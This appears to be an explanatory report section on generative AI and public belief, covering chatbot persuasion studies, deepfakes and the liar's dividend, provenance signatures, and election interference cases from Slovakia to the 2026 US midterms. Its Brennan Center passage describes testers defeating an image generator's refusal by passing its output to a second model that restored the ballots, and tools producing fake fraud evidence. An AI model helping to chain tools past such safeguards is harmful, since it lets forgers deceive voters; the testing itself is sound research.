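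Concern about swarms is based much more on what AI systems can do than on measured effects. Schroeder and colleagues expect harm mainly where platforms reward engagement and make little effort to verify accounts, and they acknowledge that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on trusted outlets. Identity checks could keep many fake accounts off a platform. Genuine campaigns make swarms harder to detect, because a few hundred real residents who suddenly post about a hospital closure may also look coordinated.

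Research on where swarms might do the most damage is at an early stage. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests that gaps in training data for African languages may limit both influence operations in those languages and defenders' ability to respond. The net effect could favour either side. An AI system that writes poor Bambara is unconvincing when it poses as a local in Mali, but moderation software that reads Bambara badly might not detect even a clumsy campaign.

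### Using the same ability to correct false beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether talking with AI could lead people away from false beliefs. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

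The result surprised people who thought that evidence could not change conspiracy theorists' minds. It also suggests that AI could be a security factor, a condition that lowers existential risk, if it helps a population agree on facts during an emergency. A health agency cannot give every doubtful citizen an expert who knows the details of a particular rumour and has time to discuss it. A chatbot could come fairly close, although correcting people's beliefs may not change how they act.

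But language models can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about that theory. A version without the usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version gave similar results. This evidence is more direct than that from the election experiments, because the researchers measured belief in the conspiracy theory itself.

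The same experiments suggest two partial remedies. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that truth has some advantage when somebody enforces accuracy. Neither remedy would help much against a propagandist who runs an unrestricted model and doesn't want to correct the false beliefs it spreads.

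How well a chatbot corrects people also depends on whether they regard it as fair. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in the United States in December 2025 and January 2026. Its 2,144 participants each held a view on economic policy that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which made the chatbot less persuasive. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, merely labelling a message as AI-generated did not have that effect in earlier research. A politician who convinces supporters that chatbots favour the other side could therefore make it harder to use AI either to mislead them or to correct their false beliefs.

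## When people stop believing true information

People who aren't fooled by hoaxes can still fail to act on good evidence. A woman who assumes that every video of rising floodwater is fake may stay in her house too long. Generative AI could cause this kind of harm even if its fakes fooled nobody. Teaching people to be suspicious protects them from hoaxes, but it can also increase general distrust and make them slower to accept the truth.

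### How cheap fakes weaken real evidence

Suppose there is a rumour that a chemical plant is leaking into a town's river, and residents think it as likely to be true as false. If the plant is leaking, there is a 50% chance that a video of the leak exists. If it isn't, there is a 1% chance that somebody has faked one. Of 1,000 such rumours, 500 would be true, and 250 of those would have a real video. Of the 500 false rumours, 5 would have a fake one. So 250 of the 255 videos would be real, and a resident who sees one can be 98% sure that the plant is leaking.

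Now suppose that cheap AI tools raise the chance of a fake from 1% to 25%. The false rumours come with 125 fakes instead of 5, so only 250 of 375 videos are real. The same video now makes the resident only 67% sure. The general rule is:

belief after seeing a video = (p × g) / (p × g + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability residents gave the claim before seeing the video, g is the chance that a real video would exist if the claim were true, and f is the chance that a fake would exist if it were false. The strength of the evidence depends on g divided by f, which falls from 50 to 2. Residents would need six independent videos with a ratio of 2 to match one with a ratio of 50, and six videos from strangers may not be independent, because the same forger may have made them all.

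Residents who are only 67% sure that a video shows a real leak are reasoning correctly, because if they believed every video they would be wrong a third of the time. But if the town will close its water intake only when residents are 90% sure of a leak, a real video that would once have been enough no longer is, and the town keeps drinking the water. The forgers don't bear this harm. Someone who fakes a leak as a joke makes real recordings less useful to people in other towns, and gives witnesses less reason to film and plant managers less reason to fear being filmed.

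Residents' doubt depends on how common they think fakes are. If the true figure were still 1% but news reports had convinced them it was 25%, they would be just as doubtful as if it really were 25%. Alarm about deepfakes could therefore do some of the same damage as deepfakes.

### The liar's dividend

If the plant really is leaking, its managers can exploit this doubt by calling the video a fake. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the size of the dividend as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording. In the example, the dividend rises from 2% to 33%. This measures how much doubt a liar can exploit, but people may still reject the lie.

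In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In most experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote these claims themselves and told participants so afterwards.

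Two of the experiments used both written reports and video. The table gives the change in support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Politician's false claim | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
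| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind the story | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who read either claim, 32% to 34% said this. The claims even reduced opposition to the politician among supporters of the other party.

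The claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest this is because people think video is harder to fake. But a politician facing a written report only had to deny it, whereas one facing a video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap between text and video. The one claim that worked against video came in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, but the country had also just held an election, so the researchers could not tell which change mattered.

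It is also unclear how much of this dividend is new. In another of the experiments, calling a story misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. A politician may therefore gain little from blaming fakes instead of just falsely denying the story. The claims also worked best against written reports, which people could invent long before AI.

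It is also uncertain whether the lies worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of those who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false claim. Participants in earlier experiments were asked a vaguer question, and their answers showed no clear change in belief. In the one experiment that added a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, the gain in support disappeared.

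Video may have become easier to deny since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video had been manipulated. They also rated the politician's leadership higher, at a little over 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology.

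However, the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the difference to participants believing the video was fake. Most participants were students, and none could have voted for either politician.

A false denial can also fail badly. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% believed him. Many commenters thought that AI could not produce the inside jokes and local slang in the recording, an argument that gets weaker as the technology improves. The comments show that a denial's success depends on who makes it, although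 popular comments are not a sample of public opinion.

A denial can help a liar in court even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. The prosecution may then have to prove that the recording is authentic.

Doubt about genuine footage can also be dangerous when nobody is lying to escape blame. Schiff and colleagues mention a video showing Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

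### How well people recognise fakes

People would have less reason to doubt real videos if they could spot the fake ones. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on five-second silent clips of a single person speaking in public, some real and some from seven recent video generators. Participants correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 76.0% of the real ones, which is only slightly better than guessing, which would average 50% across the two kinds. If half of all clips were fake, a viewer this accurate would be right 62% of the time when judging a clip to be real. Most of the nine software detectors the researchers tested performed close to chance.

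Participants wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the real clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found a similar rate for genuine crisis footage, which 20 reviewers labelled as AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgements. The group is small, but the result matters because crisis footage is among the footage a society most needs to believe quickly.

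The 87 participants in Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's *Synthetic Realities* (2025) judged 36 video clips and got 60% right. They mistook 36% of the real clips for AI and about 43% of the AI clips for real, so overall they leaned slightly towards believing the clips were real, although the paper reports that viewers tend to assume videos are synthetic. They were clearly suspicious only of natural scenery, where they mistook about half of the real clips for AI.

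*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people mistook AI-generated media for human-made media more often than the reverse. The research therefore does not establish that people have become generally disbelieving. It also shows that appearance alone is a poor guide to whether media is AI-generated, even in tests that ask people to watch for fakes.

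People also may not adjust their doubts to the number of fakes around them as neatly as the river example assumes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh et al., 2024) reports experiments with 2,215 participants in which varying the share of fabricated political speeches had no statistically significant effect on how well people told real speeches from false ones.

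### Warnings that lower belief in the truth

Warning people about fakes can also reduce their belief in true reports. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested this with an authentic political speech about the European Union's Green Deal. Some participants saw a false fact-check that labelled the video either misinformation or a deepfake. Both labels made the speech seem less credible, and the effect was still present three days later among the 788 people who completed the second survey. Participants' views on the policy did not change. They found the deepfake label less credible than the misinformation label, so an extreme accusation may persuade fewer people than a modest one.

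That experiment tested a malicious warning. Hameleers and Marquart also review an experiment by Freeze and colleagues (2021), in which misinformation warnings lowered the credibility of news articles whether or not the warnings were correct. Grohmann and colleagues cite research showing that a general warning about the threat of misinformation can have a similar effect.

The side effect matters because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign reduces belief in false stories from 20% to 15% and belief in true ones from 80% to 72%. Someone who reads 5 false stories and 95 true ones would then believe, on average, 0.25 fewer false stories and 7.6 fewer true ones. A single false story may do more harm than several true ones do good. But if the campaign's organizers measured only whether people reject fakes, they would count this result as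 a success.

Warnings about a specific fake should do less to make people doubt true reports, although they may not fully undo the fake's influence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that most participants relied on a deepfake when judging a person's guilt, even after an explicit warning that it was fake. This included people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task caused some of this effect.

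### Whether people give up

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, predict a more extreme reaction that they call epistemic learned helplessness, in which people "abandon truth-seeking because verification appears futile". A resident who is 67% sure of the leak has still learned something from the video, and another independent video would make her more confident. Residents who had given up would stay at 50% whatever they saw, so even excellent evidence could not help their town agree that the river was unsafe.

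Grey and Segerie don't measure how many people have reached this state, or whether AI put them there. The experts in Walker (2026), *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, also offer opinions. Nate Persily of Stanford thinks that people who see more artificial media may care less about what is true, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell says that constant vigilance becomes tiring. They may be right, but someone who doesn't spend twenty minutes checking a political story may have better things to do, and might check carefully if her own drinking water were at stake.

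In a 2025 study that Mohamed summarises, Liu and colleagues found more cynicism among people with little confidence in their ability to deal with AI. This is the closest thing to a measurement, and it fits the prediction, but cynicism is an attitude, and cynical people may still check information.

In the persuasion experiments with chatbots, apparent evidence still changed many participants' minds, which suggests that most people have not given up on working out what is true. But paid participants may be unusually willing to engage.

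Trust in the media has also held up in the short term. Schiff and colleagues found that it was no lower after a politician made a false claim than after the politician stayed silent. It was higher after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms the report. Grohmann and colleagues found no difference, even compared with an apology. Participants in their study who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but this may be because distrustful people are quicker to suspect manipulation.

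These experiments mostly measured the effect of a single claim. To test for helplessness, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and record how often they check doubtful stories and whether good evidence still changes their minds.

### Sources, older distrust and provenance records

People judge a recording by its source as well as its appearance, which is one reason to expect less damage. If the video of the leak comes from a reporter with a long record of honesty, the chance that she faked it may stay at 1% however many fakes strangers produce. Her video would then still make residents 98% sure there was a leak.

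Mohamed's study supports the idea that sources matter, but not that people use them well. It also covered a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, which an Israeli news presenter had shared as genuine. Of the 106 comments analysed, 82.1% expressed distrust. Of the reasons Mohamed identified in those comments, 37% concerned the source and only 10.3% concerned signs of AI. Some commenters rejected the post out of loyalty to the army, and some apparently accepted the recording as real but defended what the general seemed to say. People who choose sources by political side can reject a fake for bad reasons, and would probably reject a true report for the same reasons.

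Another objection is that distrust is older than generative AI. In Schiff and colleagues' surveys, which ended in November 2022, only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media. In 2017 a Spanish foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) treats the liar's dividend in court as an extension of an older defence, in which the accused says somebody else did it. AI may still increase distrust, but low trust today is not evidence that it has.

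Provenance records, which show where a file came from, could restore some confidence. A camera or publisher can secure them with a digital signature that a forger cannot copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that signatures would remove the liar's dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. This result comes from a model, and nobody has yet measured the effect among real viewers.

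The river example shows how large the effect on unsigned recordings could be. Suppose that 80% of real videos carry a signature. Residents can then be certain of 200 of the 250 real videos. The other 50 are mixed with 125 unsigned fakes, so an unsigned video leaves residents only 29% sure of the leak, compared with 40% if they had seen no video. A witness whose old phone can't sign videos could therefore film a real leak and leave her neighbours less convinced than if she had shown them nothing.

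A signature also cannot show that the scene wasn't staged. Someone could pour dye into the river and film it with a signing camera. And residents have to trust whoever issues the signatures, which may be difficult in a country where people already judge evidence by which side it comes from.

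## Election interference and what recent elections show

People used generative AI to mislead voters in Slovakia in 2023 and in New Hampshire in 2024. American campaigns and political groups spent at least $187 million on advertisements made wholly or partly with AI before the November 2026 midterm elections. Nobody has established that AI changed the winner of any of these elections, but the effects that persuasion experiments suggest are mostly too small to detect in an election result. Interference can also do harm without changing the winner if many people refuse to accept the result.

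### Four targets

Interference can target what voters believe, whether they can vote, how officials count the votes, or whether people accept the result. Suppose Anna is about to beat Boris for mayor by 5,050 votes to 4,950. A forged recording of Anna would produce a tie if it made 50 of her voters switch to Boris, since each switch takes a vote from her and gives him one. A text message with a false polling date would have to keep 100 of her voters at home. A corrupt official could move 50 ballots from her pile to his. To get Boris's supporters to reject the result, someone would only have to convince enough of them that Anna cheated, and no votes would need to change.

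AI is most useful for influencing what voters believe, whether they vote and whether they accept the result, because these depend on what people see and hear. A realistic video does little to help someone change the count, which requires access to ballots, machines or officials. But a fake video of an official stuffing a ballot box can convince people that somebody changed the count, so they may reject even a perfectly secure one.

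Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe election manipulation as a chain in which somebody uses AI to make synthetic media, voters form false beliefs, and the result is lost votes, unrepresentative government or political instability. They do not say how likely any of this is. Most evidence from recent elections concerns the start of the chain: how much campaigns spent, which clips they published, and which accounts a company banned. There is much less evidence about what voters came to believe, and even less about whether those beliefs changed who won.

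### Where campaigning ends and interference begins

Every campaign tries to change how people vote, so influence counts as interference only if it is illegitimate, and using AI does not by itself make it so. One advertisement in the 2026 midterms, promoted by the former Republican congressman Mike Rogers, showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and three other left-wing politicians in ancient Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. A banner on the horse read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Nobody would mistake this for real footage. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, compares satirical AI advertisements to political cartoons. If such an advertisement also carries a clear AI label,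 it is ordinary campaigning, even if its targets think it is unfair.

An AI disclaimer may not tell viewers which parts of an advertisement are fabricated. Another advertisement showed El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and included a fabricated photograph of him with four women in full-length veils. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that the advertisement carried a disclaimer that AI had created it "in whole or in part". A viewer who read the disclaimer could reasonably conclude that AI had created the board game scene and still think the family photograph was real. The group behind the advertisement said it was "grounded" in El-Sayed's public statements, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

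Unlabelled scenes also vary in how much it would matter if voters believed them. A Republican group showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments at a salon to cover up his "ugly record", with no mention of AI. Believing that the salon visit was real would be a fairly trivial mistake. It would matter much more if voters believed a clip that Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, posted of his opponent James Talarico. In it, a lifelike Talarico calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity" while writing in a Bible with crayons. In another video, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, Talarico appears to read out his own old tweets and add comments he never made. Mixing real tweets with invented comments makes the comments harder to catch, because a viewer who looks up the tweets will find they are genuine.

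One way to identify interference is to ask whether voters would judge a message differently if they knew who was behind it and which parts were invented. They would judge the Trojan horse the same way, but the invented quotation very differently. By this test, deliberately and believably fabricating an opponent's words is interference, even when a candidate openly pays for it. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 US states have some law on AI-generated media in political advertising, most often requiring a disclaimer, but there is no federal law on the subject.

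A concealed foreign network can mislead readers even if its articles contain only true statements and sincere-sounding opinions, because readers would weigh the articles differently if they knew that the American journalist who signed them did not exist. This concealment makes the network an influence operation. It is also election interference if the people behind it are trying to affect a vote.

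### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party Smer won with about 23% of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with 18%.

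Nobody has established that the Slovak recording swung the election or publicly proved who made it, although the case became a standard example of a deepfake that changed a result. As a rough check, turning a tie into a 5-point lead for Smer would have required 2.5% of all voters to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is half of the listeners if 5% of voters heard the recording, or one in 20 if half the electorate did. The second possibility is less far-fetched, but it would still be a large effect, given that the two parties have very different politics and both speakers had denied the recording.

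If Progressive Slovakia had won, the forged recording could still have given people a reason to reject the result, because it was apparent proof that the party had bought votes.

### New Hampshire, 2024

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. In an attempt to reduce turnout, the call urged Democrats to save their votes for the November election, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

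Investigators learned much more about this case than about the Slovak one. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The rival's campaign denied knowing about it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls in the United States, fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. Biden won the primary easily, even though his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in. No one knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Phone calls reach voters directly, so Kramer did not need anyone to share his message or a platform to recommend it.

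### Romania, 2024

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the result. The government then released intelligence documents that described coordinated TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu, payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. The documents suggested that a foreign state was involved and pointed to similarities with Russian operations. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

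The ruling mentioned AI along with other digital technology, and people often cite the case as an example of AI interference. But most of the methods described in the documents do not need generative AI. People can run coordinated accounts by hand or with simple software, and influencers paid to praise a candidate make their own videos. Some of the accounts may have used AI to write comments, but no one has published an estimate of how much AI contributed. TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning, so AI was central to the case if the term is defined broadly, though the system would have recommended popular videos whether a person or a machine had made them.

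Who paid is also uncertain. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the influencer campaign to the National Liberals, a mainstream party whose money had apparently ended up helping Georgescu. The evidence therefore supports the claim that hidden promotion on a platform distorted the campaign, but not an estimate of AI's share. The size of the whole effect is also uncertain, because the polls may have missed support that Georgescu already had.

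### The US midterms of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that has tracked political advertising since 2010, counted AI advertisements throughout the 2026 campaign. It published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood and from Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. KPBS reports the final total.

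| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Pro-Republican share of spending | Advertisements with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | Not reported | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 88% | 27% |
| After the election | Not reported | At least $187 million | Over 90% | Not reported |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the last Republican share as 90% of the advertisements, whereas KPBS gives it as 90% of the spending. The KPBS version fits the earlier counts better, since Republicans had accounted for only 81% of the advertisements in October.

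The researchers found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaign, so the final total is more than 3,000 times as large. Use of AI certainly grew, since 20 of the 33 advertisements in the first count had appeared since the start of April. But the researchers also got better at detecting it. In May they relied mostly on news reports, disclaimers and obvious deepfakes, and their student coders had only just begun to look for AI themselves. The change in method probably also explains part of the fall in the share of advertisements with disclaimers, because a search for disclaimers finds labelled advertisements first. The researchers say that even the later totals are too low, since they cannot detect every use of AI.

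The totals include any advertisement that AI helped to make, so they do not measure deception. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) reports that the uses ranged from lifelike deepfakes to subtle improvements in the picture. Some advertisers used AI to create crowds, and others used it to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. One candidate for governor of Oklahoma included a disclaimer that did not explain what AI had done, so viewers could not tell whether anything in the advertisement was false.

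AI advertising was not a large part of the campaign either. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports $463 million in spending in support of Senate candidates in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times the spending the researchers had found on AI advertisements in all races since the campaign began.

Most of the money went toward airing the advertisements rather than making them. Average spending in October was about $620,000 per advertisement. AI reduces production costs, but campaigns still have to pay for airtime. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, says a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK.

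### Whether the advertisements worked

After the election, political analysts and strategists told KPBS that the AI ads had not swayed voters much. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many of them were too absurd and said that true stories told by real people work better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, could not think of any memorable ones, though he considered AI useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes. Many of the candidates the ads supported lost.

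These are experienced people's judgements rather than measurements. A candidate who lost by four points might have lost by five without the advertisements, or by three. Paxton's supporters used AI against his Republican rival in the primary, which he won, and against Talarico in the general election, which Paxton lost. The effect of the advertisements can't be determined from either result. A useful study would compare similar areas where chance determined who saw them, but none of the people KPBS quotes refers to one. KPBS does cite a survey by a centre at the University of California San Diego in which about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, but the survey measured concern rather than any effect on the vote.

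The advertisements may also have had purposes other than persuasion. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) mentions a study by New York University's Center for Technology Policy, which suggested that they are probably better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing people's choice of candidate. Paxton's clip of Talarico with the crayons included a code that viewers could scan to donate, and such donations could help pay for more advertisements.

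### Foreign operations

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind an operation from Iran. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They gave ChatGPT English drafts to revise for particular publications, then had it write emails pitching the articles to editors, according to *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (Fakti.bg, 2026). They also used it to write social media comments, which attracted little attention.

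The articles mattered more than the comments because they appeared in real publications that already had audiences. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, had said in 2024 that AI does not solve such operators' main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but few followers read any particular article, and nobody has published evidence that these articles changed opinions.

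There is also no evidence that the operation was aimed at the midterms. It focused mainly on the war between the United States and Iran, and OpenAI could not establish who ran it or whether they worked for the Iranian government. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* adds that it looked like the work of a commercial firm selling influence. An earlier network with likely links to Iran came closer to election interference. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), that network's accounts posed as local residents on X and commented on American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics.

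OpenAI also closed down a Russian operation that it rated category five on a six-point scale of seriousness, compared with four for the Iranian one. The operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, some about influencing politics in Argentina and Bolivia, and occasionally for fake documents. The centre's staff produced most of its original material themselves. These cases come from OpenAI's account of its own users, so they can't show how many operations use other companies' models or escape notice.

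### How large an effect to expect

A simple formula gives a sense of the scale:

change in a candidate's vote share = share of voters reached × shift among them × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose a false story about one candidate reaches 5% of the 4 million voters in an election, and raises the other candidate's share among them by 3 percentage points. That means 6,000 of the 200,000 people reached switch candidates. If a third of the shift lasts until polling day, 2,000 of them still vote differently. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. The story changes the result only if the candidate it targets would otherwise have won by less than that.

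Very few large elections are so close, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million in 2000. A shift of 0.05 percentage points would have changed that margin by nearly 6,000 votes. In Romania in 2024, fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than 9 million separated the second-placed candidate, who qualified for the run-off, from the third. The same shift from second to third would have put a different candidate in the run-off without noticeably changing Georgescu's lead.

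The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. If the story appears two days before the vote, as the Slovak recording and the New Hampshire call did, the effect has little time to fade, and the change could be 0.15 points instead of 0.05. If it reaches half the electorate weeks before the vote, the change is 0.5 points, which would decide many more elections. The assumed 3-point shift among people reached may be too high, since political advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one point. A half-point shift would reduce the overall change to below 0.01 points. Rival campaigns may also cancel out part of each other's effect.

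The formula assumes that voters already know the candidates. People change their minds more easily about subjects they know little about, so a candidate as obscure as Georgescu could gain much more from promotion than a famous one. A large effect is therefore more plausible in Romania than in a contest between two well-known politicians, but this does not show that AI produced it.

### Why it matters that nobody has seen an effect

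If AI moved the result of an election by 0.05 points, nobody would notice. To measure a candidate's support that precisely, a pollster would need a random sample of almost four million people, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 can be wrong by three points in either direction. Results also vary from place to place for many other reasons, such as the economy or the weather, and there is no version of the same election without AI to compare them with. Not seeing an effect is therefore only weak evidence that AI had none.

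The absence of a noticeable effect is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the AI advertisements had a large effect, a small effect or no effect. Suppose also that the chance of nobody noticing an effect is perhaps 10% if it was large, 95% if it was small and 100% if there was none. When nobody notices anything, the probability of a large effect falls from 33% to about 5%. The probabilities of a small effect and no effect rise to about 46% and 49%, so the observer still can't choose between them.

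This counts against predictions that deepfakes would routinely decide elections. The midterms were a fairly demanding test because Republicans bought over 90% of the AI advertising, so any large advantage should have been easier to see than if both parties had used it equally. But Republican candidates may have faced other difficulties that hid a moderate benefit. The test also covers only the AI advertisements of 2026, many of which viewers could recognise as AI-generated. Steinhauser expects campaigns to produce AI advertisements that nobody can distinguish from ordinary footage by 2028, and to target them at individuals based on their online behaviour.

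### Fake evidence of fraud

Forgers who want people to reject an election result can now use AI to make fake evidence of fraud. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. In one set of tests, they gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, voting by noncitizens and similar subjects, using the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six consistently refused to endorse the claims. They made some smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials only count ballots when party observers are present, which no state requires.

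The researchers got very different results when they asked for pictures, audio and video. Every tool they tested produced convincing false material, including an image of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. Most chatbots also failed to recognise fakes, including ones they had made.

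Tests in October gave mixed results. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, which are much less likely to deceive anyone. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake presidential order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of its text was garbled.

The tests show what people could make, but they didn't measure how many voters saw or believed such images. The text results are also encouraging for public acceptance of election results. The Standard (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. If those voters ask a chatbot whether somebody rigged the voting machines, it will probably answer correctly that the claim is false. But if they upload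 a fake photograph of ballot stuffing and ask whether it is real, they may well get the wrong answer.

### When people reject the result

An election settles who governs only if the losing side accepts that it lost. Voters who falsely believe an election was stolen may reject the result even when every vote was counted correctly and the margin was wide. After the US presidential election of 2020, Donald Trump falsely claimed that fraud had cost him victory. Courts and recounts found no fraud on a scale close to what would have changed the result, but most Republican voters told pollsters that Biden had not won legitimately. On 6 January 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol while Congress was confirming the result.

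Generative AI was not necessary for this, because the losing candidate made the claim himself and supporters who trusted him did not need a realistic video to believe it. AI may make such claims more convincing to undecided people, or supply new false evidence faster than officials can refute it, but the example shows that technology does not cause every crisis over accepting a result. The losing side is also sometimes right, and people who refuse to accept a count that officials have falsified are defending the election.

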